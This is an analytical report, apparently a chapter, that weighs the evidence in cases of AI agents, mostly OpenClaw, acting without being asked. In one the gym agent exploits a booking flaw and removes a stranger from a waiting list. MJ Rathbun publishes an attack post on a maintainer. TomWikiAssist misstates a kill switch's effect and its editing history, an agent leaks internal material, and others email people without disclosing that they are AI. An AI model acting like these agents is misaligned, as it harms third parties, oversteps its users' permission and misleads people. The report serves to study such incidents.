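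All this makes it likely that a model wrote the posts and a person wrote the statement, though one commenter on Hacker News was almost certain that the operator had used AI for the statement too. Style can't show whether the operator asked for the posts, because a model's post looks the same whether or not someone requested it.

Shambaugh counted the operator's six-day delay in coming forward as evidence for a directed attack, reasoning that someone who was sorry about an accident would have spoken up sooner. But fear would explain the silence equally well. Several Hacker News commenters who thought the operator negligent still understood the wish to hide from an online mob, and one expected death threats.

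Keeping the agent running is harder to excuse than keeping quiet, and the operator did not explain why they did it. Leaving it running suggests that they did not much mind what had happened, but that could be true whether or not they had ordered it.

Money was another possible motive. Somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News, and a person who expected that could have profited by talking up the price and selling. Shambaugh raised this possibility but thought strangers had probably created the coin. Longterm Wiki lists two coins with the agent's name, the larger with a market value of about $569,000 and $2.3 million in trades within a day.

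The wiki found no evidence connecting the coins' creators to the operator, and people routinely launch such coins around viral stories. The agent also closed crypto-related messages on its GitHub pages as spam, even though one user urged it to claim about $57,000. This suggests the operator didn't plan the attack to sell a coin, though they could have traded in secret.

### The case that autonomy is unproven

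The sceptics on Hacker News doubted that the agent had acted on its own, because people often write angry posts after a rejection and nobody knew of an agent that had done so unasked. One commenter compared the affair to a house fire that the owner blames on a ghost, when it is far more likely that the owner is lying than that ghosts exist. Another replied that if you pay a ghost and let it play with fire, you are responsible for the damage anyway. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't settle whether the agent wrote the post unasked.

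The comparison is a little unfair to Shambaugh. The hostility was new for this agent, but publishing was routine. OpenClaw agents do publish on a schedule, and this one's website held 26 blog posts from 8 to 12 February, according to Longterm Wiki.

The sceptics are right that some of the evidence is missing. Willison, whom the wiki quotes, wrote that it is "trivial to prompt your bot" into such behaviour while staying in full control. Daniel Feenberg objected on Schneier's blog that nobody can call an agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and his objection still applies after the operator's statement. SOUL.md is only one part of what the model received. Its input would also have included the operator's messages that night, the text of the cron jobs and the agent's memory, which outsiders know only through a few examples that the operator chose.

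One sceptic on Hacker News thought the operator's statement sounded so much like the agent that the agent must have been rephrasing the operator's own remarks. This is possible, but the two would also sound alike if the operator had written parts of SOUL.md and the model had adopted the tone.

In his post on the activity data, Shambaugh considered both possibilities and concluded that "neither is good news". If an operator asked for the attack, he wrote, then anyone can now harass a chosen target with almost no effort or risk of being found. If nobody asked for it, the software met an obstacle to its goal and attacked the person responsible. In a comment after the statement appeared, he called unprompted behaviour the worse of the two, because it would show that bad actors could easily scale up such behaviour and that agents can go wrong without them.

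A critic on Hacker News replied that whether the agent acted alone decides whether what Shambaugh described had happened at all. Shambaugh's warning about harassment stands, because the attack took little effort to produce and was hard to trace, whoever started it. But the critic's objection does apply to his other claim, that this was the first case of an AI misbehaving in the wild without anyone having told it to. That claim is true only if the agent acted alone, and by Shambaugh's own estimate there is a one in four chance that it didn't.

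### The missing name

The operator was still anonymous when Shambaugh spoke to Weiss on 9 March. Shambaugh saw no way to identify the operator without going to court. One subpoena might get an email address from GitHub, another further details from Google, and so on until the records identified a person.

That route depends on having a legal claim, and Shambaugh did not seem to think he had one. In February he called the attack post defamatory, but by March he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He thought the protest would have been fair if the author had been a person turned away for belonging to some group.

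A Hacker News commenter mentioned amateur detective work that may have identified the operator, but did not link to it. Shambaugh has not confirmed any name. He had found a few clues about where the operator lived and what sort of person they were, but kept them to himself because he did not think a witch hunt would help.

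## Purchases, bookings and transfers that operators had not asked for

The operator of MJ Rathbun never gave a name. In two other well-known cases, one OpenClaw agent interfered with a gym's waiting list and another gave away a large amount of cryptocurrency. Both stories come from the operators themselves, so if they are true, there is little doubt about whose agents were involved. It is less clear what each agent did and how far its operator's words had encouraged it.

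People say an agent "went too far" when it buys or books something nobody wanted, or gets the quantity wrong in a transaction it was allowed to make. They also say it when an operator orders a purchase and later regrets it, though that is not the agent's failure.

### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to get him places in popular classes at his Melbourne gym. He had already used the agent for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting.

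The story became widely known on 10 August 2026, when the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported it, calling Bird only "Andrew". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* retells that report. The agent first found that it could reserve classes far beyond the gym's permitted booking window. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, then asked whether there was a way to move him up, and the agent removed the person at the head of the list.

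The agent then told Bird that the booking software did not check whether a member was cancelling their own reservation or somebody else's. It added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". Bird was now third. He asked the agent to put the other person back, but it replied that it could not and that the person would have to rejoin the list. It apologized and promised to leave other people's places alone.

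Bird had the agent write to the software provider about the missing permission checks. The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* adds that he received the draft on WhatsApp.

The known loss is one person's place on a waiting list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that nobody has identified this person and that there is no sign anyone told them why their booking had disappeared. If they rejoined, they would have been behind everyone already waiting, including Bird.

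Bird learned of the removal from the agent's message. If the agent had written only that he was now third, Bird could easily have assumed that somebody had dropped out. Agents sometimes report actions they did not carry out, but Bird could have checked this report by looking at his position on the list.

### What Bird had asked for

Bird asked a question and did not order anyone's removal. According to A1.ro, he said he never intended to cancel another member's place, and his immediate request to undo the change supports this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency that issues cyber security advice, described the removal as something "the user didn't explicitly approve". It called the risk *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant.

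But when he asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, it had already told him it could get around the gym's booking limits. People normally move up when somebody ahead leaves or staff make an exception, so his question invited the agent to look for another way around the rules.

In Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, this is an action derived from an ambiguous instruction. The agent treated a question about what was possible as permission to try it on a stranger. It could have described the weakness to Bird and asked before using it.

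The distinction could matter in court. IBTimes UK lists three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover such conduct, with maximum sentences of up to ten years. All three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorized. Bird apparently did not know about the removal until it had happened. If he kept any of the early bookings, he would have a weaker defence for those, because the agent had told him they broke the gym's limits. IBTimes UK found no report of charges.

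### Where the accounts disagree

Most reports, including Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, say Bird moved up one place in the queue. Tom's Hardware, The Indian Express and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) say he moved from fourth to third. Only IBTimes UK says the agent took the first slot for him, and it ends by saying he got his class.

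The agent's quoted message contradicts the IBTimes UK version, as does the arithmetic, since removing one person from the front moves everyone else up by one place. The message also shows that the person lost a place on the waiting list, so Tom's Hardware is probably wrong to say that the agent removed somebody from the class itself.

Reports conflict on whether the agent made any early bookings. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent offered Bird the option, while IBTimes UK reports that the agent said it had secured the places. The Indian Express gives both versions, and puts the bookings "months" ahead in one sentence and "several weeks" ahead in another. Bird had earlier said that the agent "could" book classes months outside the window. The agent evidently found the weakness, but the reports do not establish that it used the weakness to book early.

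### How strong the evidence is

Andrew Bird had told a shorter version months before in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, an April 2026 post on the website of the AI company Affinda. He used the episode to discuss Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. He wrote that his agent could cancel other members' reservations, but did not say that it had done so. He called the agent a bot he had built and did not mention OpenClaw.

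The most serious part of the story therefore appeared only in August. Bird may have left it out in April because it was embarrassing, particularly on a company website. He may also have embellished the story later. He has since deleted the post and, according to A1.ro, has not explained why. The post reads as if a language model drafted it, but people also use chatbots to write up true stories.

The quoted messages make the first explanation more likely, because they are specific and consistent with each other, and they make both the agent and its operator look bad. But Bird presumably gave them to ABC News, and he works in the AI industry and had already used the episode to argue that agents are powerful and worth the permissions they need.

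Neither Anthropic nor the software's developer has confirmed the events. Engadget reported that neither had responded to requests for comment. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reported that Anthropic declined to comment and that the developer refused to discuss specific security matters. The developer's logs would probably show whether somebody used Bird's account to cancel another member's place.

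ASD published its notice the day after the ABC News story. It sensibly advised keeping agents to low-risk tasks and having a person approve actions that affect other people. But the notice repeated the press report and mentioned no investigation by ASD, so it adds no evidence about what happened. The removal probably took place much as Bird described it, but almost all the evidence for this is his own account.

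### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a crypto wallet, mistakenly gave a beggar $442,000 in Lobstar tokens instead of $350, according to ITC.ua's Ukrainian news article *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*. The article identifies the agent's operator, pashpashpash, as Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash confirmed that the agent ran on OpenClaw.

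Pash kept the agent away from money and strangers for weeks until, by his own account, he got bored. He gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an X account and access to trading services, and told it "to be himself and have fun". Strangers created a cryptocurrency called Lobstar in the agent's honour and gave the agent 5% of all the tokens. They also set its wallet to receive trading fees, so it earned money whenever people bought or sold the coin.

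The agent repeatedly picked out people who replied to it begging for money, bought and sent them a few hundred dollars' worth of Lobstar tokens, and mocked them publicly. Pash did not ask for this, but he found it funny and let it continue.

The session then broke because a tool call in the history had a name longer than the 200 characters the model provider allowed, and the provider rejected every request that included it. Pash tried compaction, but that also needs a working call to the model, so it failed with the same error. He had to start a new session with an empty conversation. The files on disk survived, including SOUL.md, but they did not record that the wallet already held about 52 million tokens.

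Pash told the agent to read its old conversations to catch up, then carry on as before. A user named Treasure David soon asked for 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency), worth about $320, claiming that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 worth of Lobstar tokens. According to Pash, it checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens it held for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

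The agent got the amount wrong, but it was free to give money away, had done so before, and had not been told to stop. ITC.ua quotes Pash advising other developers not to tell agents what they must not do. After the mistake, the agent also paid people $500 each to do small errands, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. Nobody had ordered those payments individually, but they too fell within Pash's permission.

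The crash explains the error fairly well, because it left Lobstar Wilde without a summary of its history and without the usual reminder to save notes. Summer Yue's agent had at least kept a summary.

Pash's explanation has a weak point. He wrote that the memory of the gift existed only in a session the agent could no longer load, but also that the agent had read the transcripts of that session. If the transcripts mentioned the tokens, the agent overlooked them. ITC.ua mentions a user's theory that the agent instead misread the wallet data and took millions of tokens for thousands. The session transcript from that morning might show which explanation is right.

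The agent explained in a post that it had tried to send four dollars, but the stranger had asked for 4 SOL, which was worth about 80 times as much. The agent may have confused the units or been joking.

### How much it lost, and what the blockchain proves

Headlines put the loss at anything from $250,000 to $450,000. The figures differ mainly because people valued the same tokens at different moments.

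| What the figure measures | Amount | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent meant to send | About $300 | pashpashpash |
| Market price of the tokens when it sent them | About $250,000 | ITC.ua |
| Market price at the later peak | About $442,000 | ITC.ua |
| What the recipient got by selling them | About $40,000 | ITC.ua |

The lowest of the three loss figures is the most realistic. A market price applies to small trades, and there were too few buyers to absorb 5% of the supply at once. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, explains that the recipient's sale pushed the price down. The agent would probably have pushed it down too by selling everything, so it could have made perhaps $40,000 from what it gave away.

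When the agent sent the tokens, $300 would have bought about 62,000 of them, so it sent more than 800 times the intended number. A spending limit would have stopped the transfer.

Pash reported that, despite the loss, the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of that day, because the publicity set off trading and each trade paid a fee into it. A sceptic could see that gain as a motive for staging the accident. One reader commented under his post that the sequence looked like a new playbook for crypto scams.

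The Lobstar Wilde transfer can be partly traced through Solana, a *blockchain*, or shared ledger of transactions that anyone can read. Each entry shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, and the network accepts a transfer only if it is signed with the sending wallet's secret key. The ledger therefore proves that the tokens left Lobstar Wilde's wallet and shows where they went and what happened to them next. ITC.ua used it to report that the recipient sold all of them within about 15 minutes.

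SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings* puts the transfer at about 53 million tokens, slightly more than Pash's figure. Anyone can settle the difference by looking up the transfer's record. People could also connect the receiving address to Treasure David because he had published it in his request for money.

The ledger cannot show whether a person or a program used the key to sign a transfer, and Pash, who set up the wallet, may well have been able to sign for it himself. It also does not record the instruction behind a transfer or whether the recipient was really a stranger, so the ledger alone cannot distinguish a staged accident from a real one.

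Pash's account of the crash includes a specific error message, and Pash admits that the version of OpenClaw was outdated. These details make a real accident more likely. The blockchain is unusually good evidence of what happened to the tokens, but it does not show why it happened, so it does not confirm the crash.

### Garlic and online courses

Two smaller stories also circulate, one about an OpenClaw agent that ordered 2 kg of garlic while grocery shopping and another about agents that bought online courses costing thousands of dollars. Both should count as rumours unless an identifiable operator, an order confirmation or a session transcript supports them.

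The garlic order and the course purchase would also be different kinds of failure. If the operator had put garlic on the list, buying two kilograms was a mistake about quantity, which a person could also make by confusing a number of bulbs with a weight. Buying a course that nobody wanted would be a more serious failure, because the purchase itself was unrequested. But an operator who had told an agent to improve itself and given it a payment card would have partly requested the course.

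A receipt alone would not show whether an agent bought something its operator had not asked for. It proves only that somebody bought the item through a particular account, and a person who regrets an expensive purchase has a reason to blame the software. Records from the shop and the payment firm may help to show whether a program placed the order, but not what the operator had asked for.

### Why such cases become known

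The gym and Lobstar cases became public because the operators talked about them. The person who lost a place on the waiting list has not come forward and may not know that an agent was involved, and Treasure David had no reason to complain.

An operator is more likely to publish a mistake that is funny, technically interesting or good for business than one that is expensive and humiliating. Bird, quoted by Engadget, said he "didn't beat [himself] up about it". Someone whose agent had removed a patient from a hospital list would have much more reason to keep quiet, especially since criminal penalties are possible.

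Operators also cannot report what they have not noticed. Bird learned of the removal from his agent's reply, which described it plainly. If the reply had left it out, he might have been pleased to be third and would have had nothing to report.

Incident databases have the same gaps because they collect published reports. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page lists incident 1642 with the date 30 April 2026 and two reports, Bird's post and the ABC News story, which both rely on Bird's account. The OECD's entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), has a summary labeled as AI-generated and a warning not to treat it as the organization's official view.

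By August, two databases, a government notice and many news articles had covered the gym case, which involved a single removal. Entrepreneur called it the "first known Australian autonomous cyber attack". Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, since this case drew wide attention only after a national broadcaster picked it up, although Bird had described the flaw in April.

No one can work out from incident databases how often agents make unrequested purchases or bookings. That would require a count of all the transactions agents attempted, including the uneventful ones, and a reliable way to find the failures among them, and the databases have neither. Recorded incidents could rise because agents had become less reliable, but also because more people were using them or journalists had become more interested.

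## Messages and publications that nobody had requested

Recipients brought several cases of unrequested writing to light, since someone who receives a message may ask where it came from. The gym and Lobstar stories came from the operators instead. How much a recipient could find out depended largely on whose account the agent had used.

### Chris Boyd's text messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw while snowed in at the end of January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), he first had it send a news digest to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and wrote to other contacts too.

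Boyd concluded that the software "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, answered that it was "simply not done yet" and blamed the main security breaches on users who had not read the guidelines. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), which carries the full Bloomberg report, gives no technical cause for the messages, though Boyd may have found the fault when he changed the code to add his own security patches.

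A security feature called "pairing" might explain the messages to other contacts. The project's introductory page, from when it was called Clawdbot, lists pairing as the default for direct messages on iMessage, WhatsApp and similar services. An unknown sender gets a code, which the operator has to approve. Documentation included in a fix to Clawdbot's pairing software describes the procedure for the chat service Discord. Pairing makes sense for an account that belongs to the agent, but on an operator's personal account, any friend who sends a text could count as an unknown sender and get a code in reply.

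No source connects this feature to Boyd. The feature also fits the messages to contacts better than the 500 sent to him and his wife. Those look more like the result of a loop in which the software kept answering itself, though that is also a guess.

The anonymous blogger thesolai (2026) reported in *The WhatsApp Security Nightmare* that his WhatsApp account had sent a pairing code to several of his contacts, including his mother-in-law. He disconnected OpenClaw from WhatsApp and searched for the trigger, but never found it.

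He thought the code was the one WhatsApp uses to link a new device, which a stranger could use to hijack his account. It seems more likely to have been an OpenClaw pairing code, which would be much less dangerous because it does nothing until the operator approves it. He found that OpenClaw could reply automatically on WhatsApp, but did not say whether his mother-in-law had written to him first.

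If pairing was the cause, the gateway may have sent a fixed reply without involving the language model. In that case, "the agent did it" would mean only that the operator's installation sent the reply, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented it.

The rest comes from Boyd's own account. He had asked his own OpenClaw agent for a news digest, not for texts to his wife. Bloomberg quoted none of the people who received the messages, but Boyd gave his name, and his wife and contacts could have contradicted him, so his story is more credible than thesolai's.

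### An internal analysis on a public website

ClawdINT is a website where AI agents research current events and publish scored assessments of them. About a week after the site opened, an OpenClaw agent posted a cybersecurity firm's internal material there. Lukasz Olejnik, the security researcher who ran the site, wrote in *When your AI agent publishes internal data* that the agent apparently had access to an internal threat intelligence platform, a system that holds analyses of attackers and their methods. Someone from the organization that supplies the platform asked him to remove the post, and he did so immediately.

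The agent had marked its source correctly, so anyone from that organization who came across the post could see where the analysis came from. Without the label, the post would have looked like another competent assessment, and Olejnik would have had little reason to question it. The label is probably how the supplier noticed, though Olejnik did not say. The label also makes a deliberate leak less likely, since someone knowingly leaking a confidential report would be unlikely to credit the system it came from.

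The agent treated the report, in Olejnik's words, as "just another piece of information to process". A language model receives an internal report as text, just as it receives a news article. The agent's login determines whether it can open the report, but the text may not indicate who else is allowed to read it. An employee would know that from a contract, training or common sense, but an agent may need an explicit instruction, which works only if the model follows it.

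Olejnik asked whether there was a "TLP for AI agents" yet, referring to the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams use to show how widely others may share a document. Such a label would help only if the agent obeyed it. Keeping internal documents away from any agent that can publish would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

He thought the agent "did exactly what it should do" and that the problem was too much access. That is generous, because an employee who posted the same report would probably be in trouble. But he was right about the remedy, since somebody could have restricted the agent's access beforehand.

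Olejnik identified the software as OpenClaw but named neither the firm nor the operator. The label indicated where the material came from, but the operator may not have worked there, since a customer's agent could also have had access. The operator presumably wanted the agent to publish on ClawdINT, because that is the site's purpose, but nobody seems to have asked it to publish this report.

### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

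In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how volunteers recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an agent running on OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude. An editor then blocked it for running an unapproved bot.

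Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss the account's conduct. A few days later, the editor who had imposed the block asked on the agent's talk page whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to by itself. TomWikiAssist (2026) repeated the answer in *The Interrogation*, a blog post dated 12 March: "Bryan set a general direction; the specific articles were my choices." The agent added that Bryan had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

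The agent had also correctly given its operator's full name on the talk page, although nobody had asked for it, according to The Wikipedian. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, spoke to the news site 404 Media. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that he had sent the agent to Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing. So Jacobs had requested the editing in general terms and let the agent choose the articles.

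The complaints that followed are harder to classify. On its talk page, the agent accused an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked others to file a formal complaint on its behalf. It lost access to the page as a result, then wrote about the affair on its blog and on Moltbook. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* called the blog posts angry, but one of them, *The Interrogation*, is fairly calm. In it, the agent accepts that the block was fair and does not mention the complaint.

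Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience. Gizmodo took this to mean that the agent was performing "at the behest of its owner", a stronger claim than Jacobs made. His remark still matters, because readers of the post would have no reason to suspect that he might have suggested it. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh is a similar case, except that the agent's operator denied prompting it.

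A dispute over a kill switch is further evidence that a human was involved. An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. When the editor tried again the following week, the agent kept going. The editor found evidence in the code history on GitHub that the operator, Jacobs, had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, Jacobs was following the dispute closely enough to fix his agent while it was still going on.

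The agent's own account is unreliable on two points that others can check. It wrote that the string "doesn't affect my responses", but it had stopped after the first attempt. It also claimed, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, to have "been editing for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the same week as the flag. The dates are in Wikipedia's public edit history.

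Some editors suspected that a person was pretending to be an agent. Another replied that this made no difference to how Wikipedia should proceed. That is right for deciding on a block, because the account was breaking the rules in either case.

### A dating profile on MoltMatch

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, wanted to see what OpenClaw could do, so he told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The sites it joined included MoltMatch, where agents look for romantic partners for their operators. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says the agent wrote him a profile and began screening potential dates without his direction. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

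Luo's testimony identifies the agent and its operator. His instruction was vague because "other platforms" neither included nor excluded dating sites. An operator who had thought of dating sites would probably have ruled them out, or at least asked to see the profile first.

AFP also found a more serious case on the site, in which a popular profile for "June Wu", with nine matches, used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Her face was the profile's only clue to a real person, but it led to Chong, the victim, and AFP did not identify the operator.

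Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photos. He explained that agents on MoltMatch can only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, a person rather than an agent carried out the impersonation.

If agents on MoltMatch can do only what he describes, Luo's profile may have depended on an account that Luo had linked earlier. Luo would then have played a larger part in it than his story suggests, though this would not mean he had asked for a dating profile.

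### Code and email from Kai Gritun

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender described itself as "an autonomous AI agent" and offered to work on open issues in his projects. Lawson works for the security company Socket, which investigated the account.

CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's finding that a GitHub profile named Kai Gritun, created on 1 February, opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within days. Twenty-two projects accepted changes from it. The profile did not disclose that it was run by an agent, so maintainers who saw only the code may have thought they were dealing with an unusually productive person.

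The evidence that an agent was involved is the claim in the email, supported by the volume of work. A person with a good coding assistant might have done as much, so the volume doesn't show that the account was running unattended.

The evidence also doesn't show that Kai Gritun ran on OpenClaw. The email mentioned more than six accepted changes to OpenClaw's code, and Kai Gritun advertised paid help with installing and managing the software. OpenClaw is therefore a plausible guess, but a different program could have done the same work.

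Nobody has publicly claimed the Kai Gritun account. Socket suspected *reputation farming*, in which an account collects harmless contributions so that projects will trust it later. Socket compared the case to that of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, where a contributor spent years earning trust before adding a backdoor that was discovered in 2024. Socket acknowledged that the projects had gained useful code from the account.

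Socket also wrote that whether the agent had malicious instructions was "almost beside the point". The plan to build up trust and sell services may have come from an operator, or from the agent itself after it was told to earn money, and the record on GitHub would be the same in either case.

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reported in March 2026 that low-quality AI submissions were mostly reaching popular projects, which have more people to handle them. Maintainers of smaller projects feared their projects would be next.

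### Emails to researchers and journalists

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who studies whether AI could be conscious, received an email in late February 2026 titled "A note from an unusual reader". The sender claimed to be Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent, and discussed one of his recent papers. Shevlin posted about it online. *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell's Teapot to His Inbox*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the only evidence that an agent had written the email was the sender's own claim.

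The objection was sound at the time, but about a month later Alexander Yue, a Stanford University student, came forward as the person behind the agent. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* says he wrote the program himself in 306 lines of code, so it was not an OpenClaw agent. He gave the model memory, web access and a limited budget, and told it to decide for itself "what it wants to do". The agent read philosophy papers, then emailed Shevlin and two researchers at AI companies. Shevlin replied, but a fault apparently kept the agent from reading his answer.

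According to Yue, nobody asked for an email to Shevlin or anyone else. Of these cases, the email comes closest to what Gruber and Hilgert call an action the agent initiated itself. But Yue had set up the experiment to see what a model would do with that freedom, so some unrequested action was expected.

Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* summarizes a New York Times report on similar emails. The researcher Cameron Berg heard from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that offered its own perspective on AI consciousness. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord got a request for money to keep an agent running. The summary doesn't name either agent's operator or mention OpenClaw.

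Some agents disclosed that they were AI only during the exchange. Julien Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a sales pitch from "Elif" for a tool that scores pull requests. When Danjou asked how many customers the tool had, Elif said it had none and that it was an AI agent. It said its operator was Lee, a researcher in Arizona, who had given it a small budget and a mission to build something useful. Danjou appreciated the honesty, but a first name and a state are not enough to find Lee, and Danjou did not say what software Elif used.

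Another agent replied so quickly that it gave itself away. In *my bot pen pal*, Nicola Jones (2026) writes that "Hector" sent thoughtful replies to the AI newsletter she produces for the journal Nature, each within seconds of an issue going out. She looked up the domain of Hector's email address, coze.email, and found that it belonged to Coze, an AI assistant service.

When she asked who had set it up, the agent replied that its owner, Hector, had given it email access and let it reply to newsletters that matched his interests. By this account, Hector had allowed such replies but had not requested any particular one. The agent agreed that signing as Hector was misleading and changed its signature to "Hector's AI Assistant". It also wrote that it was using his email, but the address was at coze.email and may well have been created for the agent in his name.

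### Borrowed and dedicated accounts

The cases differ in whose account the agent used and in what pointed to its operator.

| Case | Account | Software | Main clue to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's messages | Operator's own | OpenClaw | The sender's name, then Boyd's own account |
| ClawdINT | Not described | OpenClaw | Source label, which led to the material's origin; operator not named |
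| TomWikiAssist | Made for the agent | OpenClaw | The agent gave a name, and Jacobs confirmed it |
| Luo's dating profile | In the operator's name | OpenClaw | Luo's own account |
| Kai Gritun | Separate identity | Not established | None public |
| Email to Shevlin | Not described | Yue's own program | Yue came forward |
| Elif | Separate identity | Not stated | The agent's claim |
| Hector | In the operator's name | Coze | The agent's claim |

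When an agent sends messages from a person's account, recipients can immediately identify the account's owner, so Boyd's contacts could call him to complain. The account also hides the agent's role, as thesolai complained about his own messages: "It looked like it came from me."

An account dedicated to an agent may not reveal who operates it. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. The account stopped editing and was blocked, but The Wikipedian does not name its operator.

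Some operators choose on principle to keep their agents' identities separate from their own. In September 2026, Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One, signed "Tenner", claimed that its operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Tenner's rules forbade it to borrow the operator's identity or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It wrote that it had set up a working email address without a domain name, a payment card or a phone number.

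A reader suspected that such emails might come from a person posing as an agent. Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. If Tenner's story is true, an operator provided the server, but the recipients can't tell who the operator was.

When an agent names its operator, the name may be invented or may belong to somebody uninvolved. Wikipedia's editors could not tell whether TomWikiAssist had named the right man, and their rules forbid revealing a user's identity. Jacobs settled the matter by speaking to a journalist. Lee and Hector are still known only from an agent's emails.

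A clear label naming a verifiable operator would help recipients most, but operators have little reason to provide one. Tenner complained to Schneier that websites turn away bots whether or not they declare themselves. On GitHub, MJ Rathbun had a pull request rejected because it disclosed that it was an agent. Kai Gritun did not disclose this on its profile, and 22 projects accepted its code.

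## What posting times reveal

Shambaugh's 59-hour record was good evidence that software was running the MJ Rathbun account, but it could not show whether the operator had told the agent what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to find out from posting times alone whether people were prompting their agents on Moltbook. Posts there about machine consciousness, a crustacean religion and the end of humanity had made headlines, and some readers took them as signs that the agents had developed ideas of their own.

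### An even rhythm and a broken one

The test relies on the heartbeat. According to Li, Moltbook's instruction file set a minimum of four hours between an agent's visits to the site. An agent that follows this schedule should post at fairly even intervals. A person may tell an agent to post at any time, which makes the intervals less even.

Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation shows how far the gaps typically lie from the mean. Dividing by the mean lets agents that post hourly be compared with agents that post daily. Perfectly even gaps give a coefficient of 0.

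Suppose the gaps between an agent's posts are 3.9, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4 hours, and the gaps differ from it by −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The squared differences average 0.005, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.005, or about 0.07 hours. Dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02.

A second agent leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.8 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 1.4. Both agents made five posts in 16 hours, so counting posts would not distinguish them.

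Li treated agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those with one above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over the fourteen days ending 10 February 2026, but only 9,838 of them had the five posts the test requires.

| Coefficient | Authors | Share | How Li read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
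| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Ambiguous |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

The calculation leaves out comments, because an agent can answer a mention without waiting for its next heartbeat. It also leaves out gaps under a second, which Li treated as duplicate submissions.

Five posts is a low minimum. A person who posts every evening after dinner, at gaps of 24, 23, 25 and 24 hours, has a coefficient of about 0.03 and would count as autonomous.

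### Checks against other evidence

An agent's posting rhythm can become irregular even when no one prompts it, so Li checked whether other signs of human influence matched the timing. Li looked in the posts for advertising, phrases suggesting that the agent had just finished an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. Li also examined the operator's X profile, including its number of followers and whether the account name looked machine-made.

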